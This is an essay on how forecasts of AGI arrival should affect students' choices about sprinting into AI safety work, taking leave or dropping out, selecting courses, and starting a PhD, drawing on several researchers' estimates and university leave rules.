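The most doubtful number may be the value of a sprint when timelines turn out longer. The freshman gave it 2, as if two years of safety research would leave a person with almost nothing of value. If sprinting teaches nearly as much as studying, its value rises from 2 to 8, compared with 10 for investing, and sprinting is the better choice at even odds.

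In the example, the student also has to make a single choice at the start. One of Kidd's commenters suggested planning in stages, following one strategy for the next few years and switching if AGI hasn't arrived. Suppose the student sprints first and invests later if there is time, and that the delay reduces the value of the investment from 50 to 40. At even odds, this plan is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 40 = 22.5, slightly less than the 25 from investing at once. Sprinting first is better once the probability of short timelines passes two-thirds. That threshold applies to a student who can return to a degree or a postponed job. For a student who would lose the place for good, the threshold is closer to the original 91%.

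### Which years matter

Both exercises treat AI's arrival as a deadline after which nothing a person does counts. Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, disagrees. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he says people should ask when they could have the most impact, rather than when AGI will arrive. For someone focused on AI, the best opportunities probably come just before and just after AGI, and if the change is slow there could be useful work for another 10 or 15 years.

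Todd plans for three scenarios, which differ in how and when AI develops. In the fastest, AI systems automate AI research within one to four years and then improve their own algorithms, making perhaps five years of progress in one year or less. In the second, the same thing happens in the early 2030s, or better algorithms alone can't sustain the acceleration and companies have to build many more chips, so very powerful systems arrive by the end of the 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop improving or become too expensive, and progress stalls until somebody finds a new approach or the economy grows enough to pay for more computing power.

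How AGI arrives affects which skills are useful. Kidd gives the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system. An excellent interpretability researcher might achieve less if AGI arrived immediately than if it arrived some years later, after the methods had time to scale.

Todd thinks everyone should plan for at least five or ten years, even people with short timelines. Part of the reason is that the average timeline is longer than the median when there is a long tail of late dates. A student who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in 3 years, a 30% chance in 10 and a 20% chance in 30 has a median of 3 years and an average of 10.5. Decisions whose value builds up year by year, such as learning a skill, depend on the average.

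Todd argues that training is still worthwhile because a year spent becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost output after roughly four or five years. The student loses one year's output and regains a fifth of a year's output in each later year, so breaking even takes five years of work, or six years including the training. Someone with exactly five years left would end up slightly behind, with 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 years' worth of output instead of 5. If the training raised productivity by 50%, two years of work would be enough. Todd thinks many people can gain more than 20%, for example by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy. Beginners also give up less by training, because they would have produced little in that year.

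These gains are much smaller than the 25-fold difference in the freshman's example (2 against 50). Ordinary training might raise someone's output by half, or perhaps double it. A 25-fold difference would have to come from something like founding an organisation or helping to start a research field, and few students who invest slowly will do either.

### Does early arrival deserve extra weight?

The freshman advises betting on the future in which one has the most leverage, even if it isn't the most likely one. Many people in AI safety accept this principle but reach the opposite conclusion, that students should plan for early arrival, because they think leverage is highest in that case.

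One argument for early work is that it is neglected. One of Kidd's commenters noted that being one researcher in a field of 300 seems more useful than being one of 1,500. If each doubling of the field does the same amount of good, a common assumption about diminishing returns, an additional person in the smaller field does five times as much good.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gives further reasons to plan for short timelines. Work for the near future is easier to target well, because less will have changed by the time it is needed. Short timelines are also more dangerous, and he thinks most efforts do more good when there is more danger to reduce. People may also think more clearly about concrete problems a year or two away than about a distant, abstract future.

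The case for planning around a later arrival depends on growth. Money earns returns, researchers train other researchers, and later work builds on earlier ideas. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), a rough research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, puts the effective altruism community's past growth at 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would multiply by between two and six from 2027 to 2035. Later arrival would also give people more time to work out which problems matter, and might let them hire large numbers of AI workers as capable as humans but still under control.

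Growth in the AI safety field helps the community as a whole more clearly than it helps a student deciding when to contribute, because a field six times larger can do more even though each member adds less. Students gain most from a long horizon if they help the field grow, by training others or starting an organisation that lasts.

MacAskill and Taylor think that this debate has overlooked something. Reducing the risk of AI takeover, meaning AI systems seizing control from people, is only as valuable as the future it protects. They write the benefit as a product:

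takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

How well the future goes also depends on when AI research is fully automated. The authors compare three dates: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. If it happens by 2027, change will probably be very fast, and they see a greater danger that a handful of people end up controlling almost all the world's resources. By 2045, China is about as likely as the United States to be leading, and the authors think authoritarian control of AI would make the future worse. They therefore rate 2035 highest.

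Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the probability of avoiding four kinds of failure in each scenario, then multiplied the four probabilities together. The failures were extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes such as war or engineered pandemics, power going to people with bad values, and good people failing to reach or agree on good conclusions. Taylor's estimates for 2027 were 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which give 0.21. For 2035 they were 80%, 96%, 65% and 55%, which give 0.27. MacAskill's products were 0.044 for 2027 and 0.068 for 2035.

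By these estimates, a future without takeover is about 30% (Taylor) or 50% (MacAskill) more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. A person therefore has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they can reduce takeover risk by over 30% or 50% more there than in the 2035 scenario. On MacAskill's figures, someone who could cut the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to cut it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to have more leverage there.

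The threshold doesn't account for how likely each scenario is, so the student has to factor that in. A student who thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035 should plan for 2027 even if they would reduce risk only about 65 to 75% as much in that scenario as in the 2035 one. A student who thinks 2027 is half as likely as 2035 should plan for it only if they would reduce risk about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much in that scenario.

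Forethought suggests that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start immediately should focus on early arrival, because they probably meet the threshold. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. People who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing AI takeover, for example by making it harder to seize power with AI, should tentatively plan for AI arriving in 2045. Their work is useful only if humanity avoids a takeover, which is more likely if AI arrives late.

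Most undergraduates are not among the people advised to focus on early arrival. A first-year student at the end of 2026 has about a year until the end of 2027, and few could learn the field and change anything in that time. Experienced researchers have leverage under short timelines because they are already useful, and a student doesn't gain that leverage by sharing their forecast. A student who has already done good safety research is in a different position. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Todd for 80,000 Hours, makes a similar comparison between a new graduate and a senior government official, whose opportunities peak at very different times.

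MacAskill and Taylor put little trust in their figures. They began by thinking that a later arrival would make for a better future, and changed their minds partly because they had not fully considered China's growing influence. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could make 2027 come out highest. Taylor's estimates of how good the future is likely to be are also three to five times as high as MacAskill's, depending on the scenario. Their agreement on a ratio of 1.3 to 1.5 is therefore weak evidence for it, but the formula still helps correct arguments that consider only how much risk one can remove.

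### Ord's case for broad timelines

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues against choosing between short and long timelines. Well-informed people disagree about the arrival date, and Ord thinks anyone with a narrow range must assume that equally informed people who disagree are almost certainly wrong. He recommends spreading probability over a wide range of dates and choosing plans that account for the whole range.

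Even people with short timelines make forecasts wide enough to affect a student's plans. Ord divides Kokotajlo's March 2026 distribution by American presidential terms, which gives a 28% chance that AI matching top experts arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. A student who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would be ignoring 65% of the probability.

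Ord warns against treating every credible date as equally acceptable and picking the most convenient, as a student who dislikes disruption might pick 2045. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, which may not happen until AI has already transformed the world. In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord compares the situation to that of a town near a volcano, where experts disagree about whether it will erupt within a year or in ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts soon, and it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case the eruption comes later.

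Many valuable projects take years to pay off, including founding an organisation, finishing a doctorate, writing a book or rising through a government department. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only 1 in 5, and a book takes about five years from the first plan to a real effect on the world. A book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would have had if transformative AI were not coming, though Ord once thought it was too late to write another.

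The discount gives a rule for comparing projects. If p is the chance that AI arrives before a slow project is finished, the slow project is better than a quick one when its impact would be more than 1/(1 − p) times as large.

| Chance that AI arrives before the project pays off | How many times more impact the slow project needs |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |

In the July interview, Ord accepted that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value, but he thought that a project with 10 or 100 times the impact would easily make up for either loss.

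This rule considers only the danger of finishing too late. Ord accepts that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and says this sometimes matters more than the danger of being late. If neglect makes an hour of direct work today three times as valuable as an hour in five years, a slow project with a 20% chance of being too late needs 3.75 times the impact to be worth choosing, instead of 1.25 times. Ord guesses, without offering data, that when somebody's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still their best about half the time once AI timelines are taken into account, because people's best options are often several times better than their second best.

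Two of Toby Ord's own projects show how much slow work can achieve when it finishes in time. In 2009, he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. He also hesitated to write *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, because he feared AGI was too close. The book came out in time, and he often meets people working on those threats who say it inspired them. Because both projects had the years they needed, they are weak evidence of how often slow projects finish in time.

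Ord also thinks plans for long timelines should allow for the world having changed. Nine years before 2026 there were no large language models, and by 2035 there may be different leading companies, a different political order and much stronger public feeling about AI. A student preparing for 2035 should therefore rely less on the details of today's AI companies and spend less time following daily AI news.

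### Hedging, betting and Greenblatt's reply

Ord distinguishes hedging against early arrival from betting on it. Hedging means giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability would justify, because that is when people are least prepared. A group that thinks early arrival is 30% likely might spend half its effort on it. Betting means spending nearly all of that effort on early arrival, as if it were certain. Ord strongly recommends that governments hedge more. He thinks people already working on AI risk hedge heavily and may have started betting, though he admits nobody has a full picture of what they are all doing.

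Replying in the essay's comments, Greenblatt agreed with many of its points but thought that most people, weighted by how good they are at the work, should still focus on short timelines. He gave about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Along with the claims about leverage, he argued that work aimed at short timelines is usually useful if AI arrives later, while work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if AI arrives early.

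The difference between Greenblatt's and Ord's probabilities explains less of their disagreement than one might expect. Greenblatt's 50% chance within five years means a slow project needs twice the impact of a quick one to be as worthwhile, while Ord's 20% means it needs 1.25 times the impact. Many projects that meet Ord's threshold would also meet Greenblatt's. Greenblatt and Ord are also forecasting different events, automated AI research and a transformed world, which may be some time apart.

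How well short-timeline work carries over to longer timelines matters more. In the freshman's example, raising this number from 2 to 8 reversed the result. Greenblatt's view is plausible for a student who spends the sprint on supervised research, which teaches skills with many later uses, but less so for one who rushes to produce something for a particular year's AI systems. Forethought partly agrees with Greenblatt, noting that direct work on short timelines builds a research community that can later turn to other problems. But it adds that some work for long timelines, such as building an AI safety community in China, takes so long that people need to start early.

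Greenblatt was most sympathetic to the objection that a large share of the work should aim to improve the future in ways beyond preventing takeover, and that this work has more leverage if AI comes later. He disagreed with both claims but was very uncertain. Students drawn to this work therefore have a reason to plan for later dates, one that even an advocate of short timelines takes seriously.

### One student and the whole field

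In the July interview, Ord recommended that individuals specialise while the community as a whole covers every plausible date, rather than every student dividing their time between early and late dates. People who can achieve something now should keep doing it, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't abandon it because AI might come first.

A simple model shows why the community should prepare for both early and late arrival. Suppose a field has 100 members, early arrival is 70% likely, and each doubling of the people preparing for a date does the same amount of good if that date is right. The best division is then 70 people preparing for early arrival and 30 for late arrival. The value of adding a person to either group is proportional to the probability of that date divided by the number of people already preparing for it. If 90 people are preparing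 for early arrival and 10 for late arrival, that ratio is 0.7/90, or about 0.008, for early arrival and 0.3/10, or 0.03, for late arrival. A student who expects early arrival would still do almost four times as much good by preparing for late arrival.

Kidd makes the same point in a last caution, asking what would happen if everyone followed the exercise. One commenter answered that if everyone chose to start a doctorate, the community would produce less research in the meantime, and other machine learning researchers would have less of it to engage with. The opposite mistake is just as possible. Students get their timelines from a few shared sources, so a change in one respected forecast could push hundreds of them in the same direction at once.

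Nobody can calculate this exactly, because nobody knows how the field divides its effort. But when the division is roughly right, an additional person does about as much good in either group, so the student can choose the work they would do best and most willingly.

Spreading out also reduces the need for individuals to be cautious. Suppose the freshman is risk averse and values impact by its square root, so that 50 units are worth 7.1 and 5 units are worth 2.2. The sprint is then the better choice once the probability of short timelines passes 72%, instead of 91%. Risk aversion makes sense for someone who would be miserable to have achieved nothing, but less sense for someone who cares only about how things turn out for the world, because one student's efforts are a tiny part of the total. The risk of being unprepared for an early or a late date falls on the field as a whole, which can reduce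 it by having some people prepare for each.

Some students will later find that they planned for the wrong date. Ord thinks people give too much weight to the prospect of feeling like a "chump" when AI makes years of their work obsolete. If a project has an even chance of finishing in time and would then have ten times the impact of the alternative, starting it is the right decision, even if AI arrives first.

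## Are students leaving their degrees, and when does leaving make sense?

In August 2025 Forbes reported on students leaving Harvard and MIT because they feared superintelligent AI. Adam Kaufman had left Harvard to work at Redwood Research. Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, had become a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and had no plans to go back.

Blair told Forbes she was concerned that she "might not be alive to graduate because of AGI", and said she expected human extinction in a large majority of scenarios. Landymore's headline, *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, overstates the first remark by changing "might" to "will". According to the article, she also left because she had gone to MIT hoping to meet other people who wanted to make AI safe, and was disappointed. A student with that complaint might leave even if they expected AGI to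 be twenty years away.

The only figure for Boston comes from Jurković, who was active in Harvard's AI safety club. After graduating, he estimated that about 10 students in the city had dropped out or taken leave because of AGI over three years. The number had been rising slowly, and he expected many more to follow. His estimate is much smaller than the exodus described in a Times of Israel blog post by Hooper.

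Harvard averages 235 leaves of absence a year for all reasons, according to Harvard College's *How to take a leave of absence*, or about 700 in three years. Even if all ten students who left over three years had been Harvard students on leave, they would make up only about 1.4% of that total.

Three departures a year is about 3% of the 100 or so Boston students considering safety careers. About 3% of Harvard College's roughly 7,000 undergraduates also take leave each year. The comparison is loose because Jurković counted only departures motivated by AGI, and students in safety groups also leave for ordinary reasons. There were also far fewer such students when he started university, so the early rate may have been higher. His figure is one well-connected person's estimate, and the universities' totals don't separate students by motive.

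### Founders and lab recruits

Much of the discussion about students leaving university for AI concerns people who want to join the industry, not people who want to protect the world from it. *Three students reflect on decisions to leave Stanford* (Chan, 2026) describes a steady minority who leave to pursue promising projects. One of them, Keven Pi, plans to take leave to run a company that digitises hospital records and workflows in East Africa and has already reached about 300 clinics. He is leaving because he can't keep up with both classes and late-night calls across three continents, not because of AI timelines. Stanford also loses few students overall. According to the university's 2025–26 data, 2.54% of its first-year students did not return for a second year.

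Investors and AI executives encourage such departures. *Silicon Valley AI Academy Seeks ‘Main Character’ Students* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is opening an unaccredited academy that will charge Ivy League tuition and promises to teach young people to excel in the AI era. In August, Sam Altman of OpenAI told technology interns that four years is too long for college, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says four years is too long for college* (2026).

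In November, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped develop its early reasoning models, gave the advice closest to the safety argument. Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI* quotes him advising promising students "to drop out of university and join the labs now". Brown expects rapid progress over the next two years and says people he hired before they finished their final year performed exceptionally well.

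Brown's evidence comes only from students OpenAI chose to hire, so it can't show what happens to students who leave and aren't hired. Joining a lab is also a different choice from Blair's or Kaufman's. Some lab staff work on safety, but others make AI more capable, and many members of safety groups want that work to slow down.

There is little evidence from start-up founders that dropping out leads to success. Chan cites figures showing that about 5% of the founders of unicorns, start-ups valued at over a billion dollars, had dropped out of college, compared with a general dropout rate of 4%.

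### How much of a career is one year?

Jurković gave Forbes the main argument for leaving: "every year spent in college is one year subtracted from your short career." One more year at university takes up 2.5% of a career for someone who expects to work for 40 years, but 12.5% for someone who expects AI to be able to do the job in 8.

The share of a career that one year takes up depends on whether the career ends at AGI or at full automation of the economy. In the same interview, Jurković put AGI about four years away and full automation five or six years away. If a person can keep doing useful work until full automation, one year is 17 to 20% of the career, rather than 25%. Dates from forecasting sites can be especially misleading here. One widely quoted Metaculus question counts a system as AGI if it passes four tests, including assembling a complicated model car. An AI could pass them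 all without being able to carry out a plan over several weeks, so that date may come well before AI can replace a researcher.

A student with a spread of dates has to average over them. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI ends careers in 3 years, a 25% chance that it does so in 7, and a 50% chance that it takes 25. The expected career is

0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.5 × 25 = 15 years

and one year is about 6.7% of it. That is nearly three times the share for a conventional career, but only about half the share for someone certain of 8 years.

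This average treats a year of work as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Someone who thinks that work does more good under short timelines could instead average the share of a career that one year takes up. That share is 33% for a 3-year career, 14% for a 7-year career and 4% for a 25-year career, which gives a weighted average of about 14%. This assumes that a 3-year career does as much good in total as a 25-year one, so each year of the shorter career counts for over eight times as much. That is a strong assumption, and most of the case for leaving at these probabilities depends on something like it.

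The share also measures only what a student gives up. Todd's break-even test for training applies to degrees too. The table shows how much a degree must raise a person's yearly output to make up for the working time it takes, assuming the person could otherwise start useful work at once.

| Years of study left | Career certain to last 8 years | The 3, 7 or 25-year spread | Career certain to last 40 years |
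|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 7% | 3% |
| 2 | 33% | 15% | 5% |
| 3 | 60% | 25% | 8% |
| 4 | 100% | 33% | 11% |

A final-year student with the mixed forecast should therefore finish if the degree would make later work at least 7% more productive, for instance by opening up better jobs. A first-year student has a stronger case for leaving, because the remaining three years would have to bring a 25% gain to justify staying. But first-years are also the least likely to have a useful job to go to.

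The sum counts every year of work equally, but beginners produce little. Suppose a new researcher produces 0.2 units in the first year, 0.5 in the second and 1 in every year after that. If AI arrives in three years, someone who leaves university now produces 1.7 units. Someone who stays for a final year, learns nothing useful and then starts work produces only 0.7. Staying reduces the total by a full unit because it removes the last and most productive year of work.

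But if the year at university teaches as much as a first year in the job would have, the student starts work at the second-year level and produces 1.5 units in the two years left. Staying then reduces output by only 0.2 units. Both losses are the same whether AI arrives in 7 years or 25, so the output lost by staying varies fivefold depending on what the student learns at university. A student who spends half the week on supervised safety research gives up much less by staying than one who spends the whole week on required courses.

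### What a leaver gives up

Employers use degrees to help judge applicants they have never met. One doctoral researcher, answering a student who wondered whether to leave a computer science course, argued that AI may make degrees more valuable for this purpose. Employers can also test applicants directly, but when everyone can produce competent work with AI, tests distinguish between applicants less well, and employers may rely more on credentials. The researcher advised almost everyone against dropping out unless they already had an excellent alternative.

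A degree seems to matter less as a signal within AI safety. Most of the programmes in Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) state that applicants need neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. They may not readily take people without a bachelor's degree, though Blair and Kaufman both found work without finishing one. The signal matters more to someone who later has to look for a job outside the field because funding has dried up or they didn't like the work. David Pantera, who already had a bachelor's degree when he left Stanford's business school after a year and who now builds AI models at Google DeepMind, told Chan that a bachelor's is more of a minimum requirement than a master's.

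Students who leave their degrees lose money mainly if their timelines turn out to be too short. Suppose a student one year from graduating could earn $60,000 a year by leaving now or $80,000 a year after finishing, and that pay stops mattering once AI arrives. Leaving brings in an extra $60,000 in the first year and costs $20,000 in every later year. If AI arrives in 3 years, the student who left ends up $20,000 ahead. If it takes 7 years, they end up $60,000 behind, and if it takes 25, they end up $420,000 behind.

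With the probabilities used earlier, the expected loss is about $220,000. The salaries are invented, but any lasting pay gap gives the same pattern. Someone trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe may accept this loss, but it is large enough to include in the decision. Sceptics who expect AGI to come late haven't been proved right or wrong yet either. Gary Marcus told Forbes in 2025 that AGI within five years was extremely unlikely, and most of that period is still to come.

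International students have less choice. A student on leave from MIT may be unable to keep a valid visa and would then have to leave the United States, according to MIT's *Withdrawals or Leaves of Absence*. This can rule out taking leave to work in Boston or San Francisco. Jurković, an international student himself, thinks he would probably have dropped out by his third year if he had been American, but he finished his bachelor's degree because he needed it to stay in the country. A safety programme outside the United States might avoid the visa problem, but the student would still need permission to come back and finish the degree.

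### Taking leave instead

American students at Harvard and MIT can usually leave without giving up their place. MIT's present system grew out of a review that recommended letting students take one leave of absence of up to two years, for reasons ranging from a good opportunity to "simply clearing one's head" (MIT, 2016). *How to leave MIT*, in the student newspaper The Tech (2016), reports that the rules as first adopted allowed one such leave for any reason, if students declared it within ten days of that term's registration date, and let them return with minimal paperwork. The two-year limit may have changed since then, so it is worth checking before planning a leave.

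Students on leave from MIT must apply to return, and MIT's *Supporting a Student on Leave* says the university asks for a letter from the student's adviser with a plan for completing the degree. MIT won't consider anyone who has since earned a bachelor's degree elsewhere or is studying for a degree at another institution. Students on leave have 72 hours to move out of campus housing and aren't guaranteed a room when they return, according to MIT's *Leave of Absences for Undergraduates*.

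Around the time the new rules came in, The Tech's *How to leave MIT (and come back)* reported that 98% of students who applied to return that autumn were readmitted, compared with a historical average of about 70%. These figures leave out students who never applied.

Harvard describes leave as an "indefinite pause". Students who want one petition the college's Administrative Board through their resident dean, the official who oversees their academic progress. Harvard College's *Student Handbook* (2026) makes the date of the petition important:

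- Students in good standing who petition by the seventh Monday of term normally get an ordinary leave. They can return in any later term by giving twelve weeks' notice, as long as they can still finish within the college's time limits.
- After the seventh Monday the leave is marked "late in the term", and the student must petition to return and show that they are ready.
- After the tenth Monday the student ordinarily can't register for the next term either.
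- First-year students who leave during their first term ordinarily can't come back until the following autumn.

In practice, students need to decide more than twelve weeks ahead. Harvard College's *Returning from a leave* asked students to announce a return for autumn 2026 by 1 February and a return for spring 2027 by 16 October. A student who took leave for a spring research programme would have to announce an autumn return in February, long before knowing whether the programme would lead to a job. A student whose position fell through in December 2026 would have missed the deadline for returning in the spring.

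Without special permission, Harvard students on leave also can't go onto university property, take part in student organisations or hold Harvard jobs. Many members of AI safety groups do their safety work through the club or under graduate students on campus, and someone who takes leave to spend more time running a campus group could be barred from taking part in it. Students on leave can still consult the careers office and, with their dean's approval, may be able to apply for Harvard funding.

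Even with these restrictions, being able to return removes most of the financial risk. In the pay example, a student who left for good was $420,000 behind if AI took 25 years. A student who worked for two years, came back for the final year and then earned the graduate salary would be only $40,000 behind. The option to return also made sprinting less risky in the freshman's example.

A leave can become permanent even when the student didn't plan it that way. Pantera left business school on the last day of his first year with no intention of dropping out, and gradually changed his mind. Students in AI safety could be more likely to stay away, since anyone who still has short timelines after two years will probably feel even less able to spare a year for a degree. Students can reduce this risk by writing down, before they leave, the conditions under which they would return, such as failing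 to find a permanent job within a year.

### Drop out to do what?

When friends asked Jurković whether they should leave, he replied, "Drop out to do what?" He encouraged them to take a full-time role in AI safety if they had one, but hesitated if they planned to study on their own and look for work. He calls university "a great waiting room", because students can build their skills and keep applying for jobs without leaving a gap in their CVs. Once they have a job, or a place on a programme such as MATS or Astra, he thinks they should leave.

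Jurković's advice is more cautious than what he thinks he would have done himself. He says that without the visa problem, he would probably have left by his third year to work on safety full-time or to study full-time in preparation for it. His advice seems the better guide because, as Larkin notes, the programmes run only once or twice a year with short application windows, and many of the winter cohorts had already closed by October 2026. A student who leaves in November without an offer may have to wait months for applications to open. Nearly every programme has a form for registering interest between rounds, which students can fill in while still at university.

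Suppose a strong student has a 10% chance of getting into each programme and applies to six a year. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one offer is 47% within a year and 72% within two. The true combined chances are probably lower, since whatever weakens one application tends to weaken the others. On these figures, a student who leaves university before getting an offer is more likely than not to spend the year without a place, while one who applies from university and fails has still completed another year of the degree.

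People who have finished their degrees can face the same wait for a position, without a university place to fall back on. One Canadian computer science graduate, responding to Jurković's account, was living on savings while applying for fellowships, and kept a public study journal to stay focused. The graduate had worried that the degree took time away from AI safety, and finishing it hadn't led straight to a job in the field.

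A Harvard student who gets an offer in the twelfth week of term is usually better off finishing exams before starting, since a late petition could block registration for the next term. Most employers and programmes that want a student in November will probably still want them in January. A permanent job is also a much better reason to leave than a three-month fellowship, which may fit into a summer or a single term's leave.

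Students without an offer sometimes have other good reasons to leave, such as a mentor who has agreed to supervise them full-time, or savings and an unusually good record of finishing research on their own. They should still compare what they would do in the next six months if they left with what they could do while enrolled. Jurković did research, recruited other students and worked part-time in AI safety without leaving Harvard.

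### Staying enrolled and studying less

Jurković instead changed how he used his degree. He avoided courses with long weekly problem sets, such as operating systems and theoretical statistics, unless they were obviously useful, like linear algebra and introductory statistics. He ruled out majoring in computer science or statistics because both required several demanding courses that he thought would add little to his safety work. Harvard lets students propose their own major, and he designed one that he estimates freed hundreds of hours for AI safety. At another university he would probably have chosen applied mathematics, which looks respectable on a CV and has fewer time-consuming requirements.

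Jurković justifies these choices with the same argument about shares of a career. Harvard's normal load is four courses a term, so one course is about an eighth of a year's study. That is 0.3% of a 40-year career, 1.6% of an 8-year career and 4% of a 3-year one. He writes that for someone with less than a decade to work, each difficult course takes up entire percentage points of their remaining productive time. But a student who drops a hard course usually has to take an easier one in its place, so they save only the difference in time between the two.

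Harvard students have other ways to free up time. They may ordinarily take five courses in one term and use the extra credit to take fewer in a later term, as long as they keep up the required yearly average. A student could take more courses in the autumn and leave much of the spring for research. With the instructor's approval, students can also switch a graded course to pass/fail as late as the eleventh Monday of term.

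Students give up less by cutting back on courses than by leaving, and the choice is easier to undo, but it still has drawbacks. Jurković thinks he cut back a little too much. He now regrets not taking more advanced statistics, because his work often depends on it. Someone planning a 40-year career takes a broad range of hard courses partly because nobody knows which will be useful, and that uncertainty remains when the career is shorter.

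A rough calculation can help show which courses are worth taking. Suppose a hard course takes 150 more hours than an easy one, or 7.5% of a 2,000-hour working year. If a student is sure to use the material and has three years to work, the course makes up for the extra time if it raises output by 2.5%. Over the 15 years expected in the earlier example, it needs to raise output by only 0.5%. If the material has only a one in ten chance of being relevant, it has to raise output ten times as much when it is, by 25% over three years or 5% over 15. By this test, advanced statistics looks worthwhile for most people planning empirical research, even those with very short timelines, while operating systems is a reasonable course to skip unless the student expects to build software infrastructure.

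The calculation suits people who will contribute through steady, competent work. Another reader of Jurković's account pointed out that some people contribute mainly through rare, exceptional results, and that it could make sense for them to spend half their time on obscure theory of uncertain relevance. The reader thought a few years of college wouldn't provide enough of that theory. The Canadian graduate, who wanted to do alignment research, found much of the mathematics in the degree valuable, but much less of the computer science.

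## Is a PhD still worth starting?

Taking leave from a bachelor's degree affects a year or two, but a PhD takes three to seven years, depending on the country. Someone who applies this winter would start in autumn 2027 and finish around 2032. On some of the forecasts that safety students follow, AI will be doing most AI research by then. But PhD students spend most of those years on research, and with the right topic some of it is direct work on AI risk, which undergraduate coursework almost never is. How much a student gives up by starting a PhD therefore depends on the topic and supervisor, as well as on how soon AI reaches that point.

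### Lawsen's sum

A simple way to price the delay comes from Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. Alex Lawsen, then a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, took a Metaculus forecast whose median for AGI was July 2027 and used its whole spread. Forecasters gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, almost six years away. They also gave a 9% chance that it had arrived already, which a student making plans could leave out, so the remaining probabilities added up to 91%. If work done after AGI is worth nothing, a career that starts six years late keeps

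41 / 91 = 45% of its value

The delay pays off if it makes the person a little more than twice as effective, since 91/41 is about 2.2.

The forecasters gave only 7% to 2027 itself and 11% to dates after 2050, so a student couldn't conclude from the median alone that a PhD ending in 2029 was pointless. Lawsen didn't trust the exact figures, because this kind of prediction is so hard, and thought the extra uncertainty should flatten the curve. That would put more weight on late dates and, as Lawsen conceded, possibly on very early ones too. Lawsen also thought it very unlikely that work after AGI would be worthless.

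### The sum for a PhD that starts in 2027

The July 2027 median suggests that Lawsen was using Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which sets a fairly low bar. Its median was 17 October 2027 in October 2025, and Metaculus showed 3 September 2027 in 2026. The median date has barely moved in over three years, so the wait until then has fallen from more than four years to months. Only about a quarter of the probability now falls after November 2029. Lawsen's calculation, applied literally to a six-year delay, would now require a PhD to make its holder perhaps four or five times as effective.

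A weakly general system is a poor marker for the end of useful research, though. The February 2026 survey of safety leaders used a more demanding one, AI able to do over 90% of jobs, and the median answers were a 25% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2033. Linear interpolation gives about a 40% chance that such AI arrives before a five-year PhD ends in autumn 2032. That leaves 60% of the value, so the PhD has to make its holder about 1.7 times (1/0.6) as effective to make up for the loss. Ord applies the same discount to any slow project.

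The 40% is interpolated between the survey's median 25% and 50% dates, and no respondent gave it as an answer. The two medians need not describe any one person's forecast, because all 59 respondents gave a 50% date but only 48 gave a 25% date, and the person with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the other. Someone who did hold both median views would have to put the chance of arrival by autumn 2032 between 25% and 50%, whatever the shape of the curve, so the required gain would be between 1.3 and 2.

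There are also reasons to try earlier dates. The leaders answered nine months before METR's report on Anthropic, and their definition included manual jobs. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted in 2025 that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026.

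The next table repeats the calculation for several forecasts. Except for Lawsen's own figures, the values come from joining the published points with straight lines, extending those lines where necessary, and treating each forecast as if one person held it.

| Forecast | Chance AI arrives before the PhD starts | Chance it arrives before the PhD ends | Gain the PhD must bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsen's 2023 figures, six-year delay | 9% | 59% | 2.2 times |
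| Safety leaders, February 2026 | About 0% | 40% | 1.7 times |
| The same, with every date two years earlier | 14% | 56% | 2.0 times |
| Metaculus, general AI, 2026 | 20% | 58% | 1.9 times |

The last row uses a harder Metaculus question, whose median moved from June 2033 to November 2030 within about a year. Moving the dates changes the required gain less than one might expect, and it rises steeply only for students who are nearly certain of early arrival.

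### Counting the research done on the way

Lawsen's calculation treats a PhD as pure delay, a model Lawsen calls badly wrong. A PhD is usually closer to an entry-level research job than to more years of school, although the first year or two of an American programme can consist largely of classes. As examples of useful output from PhD students, Lawsen cites Alex Turner's thesis and a paper Collin Burns wrote in only the second year of a PhD.

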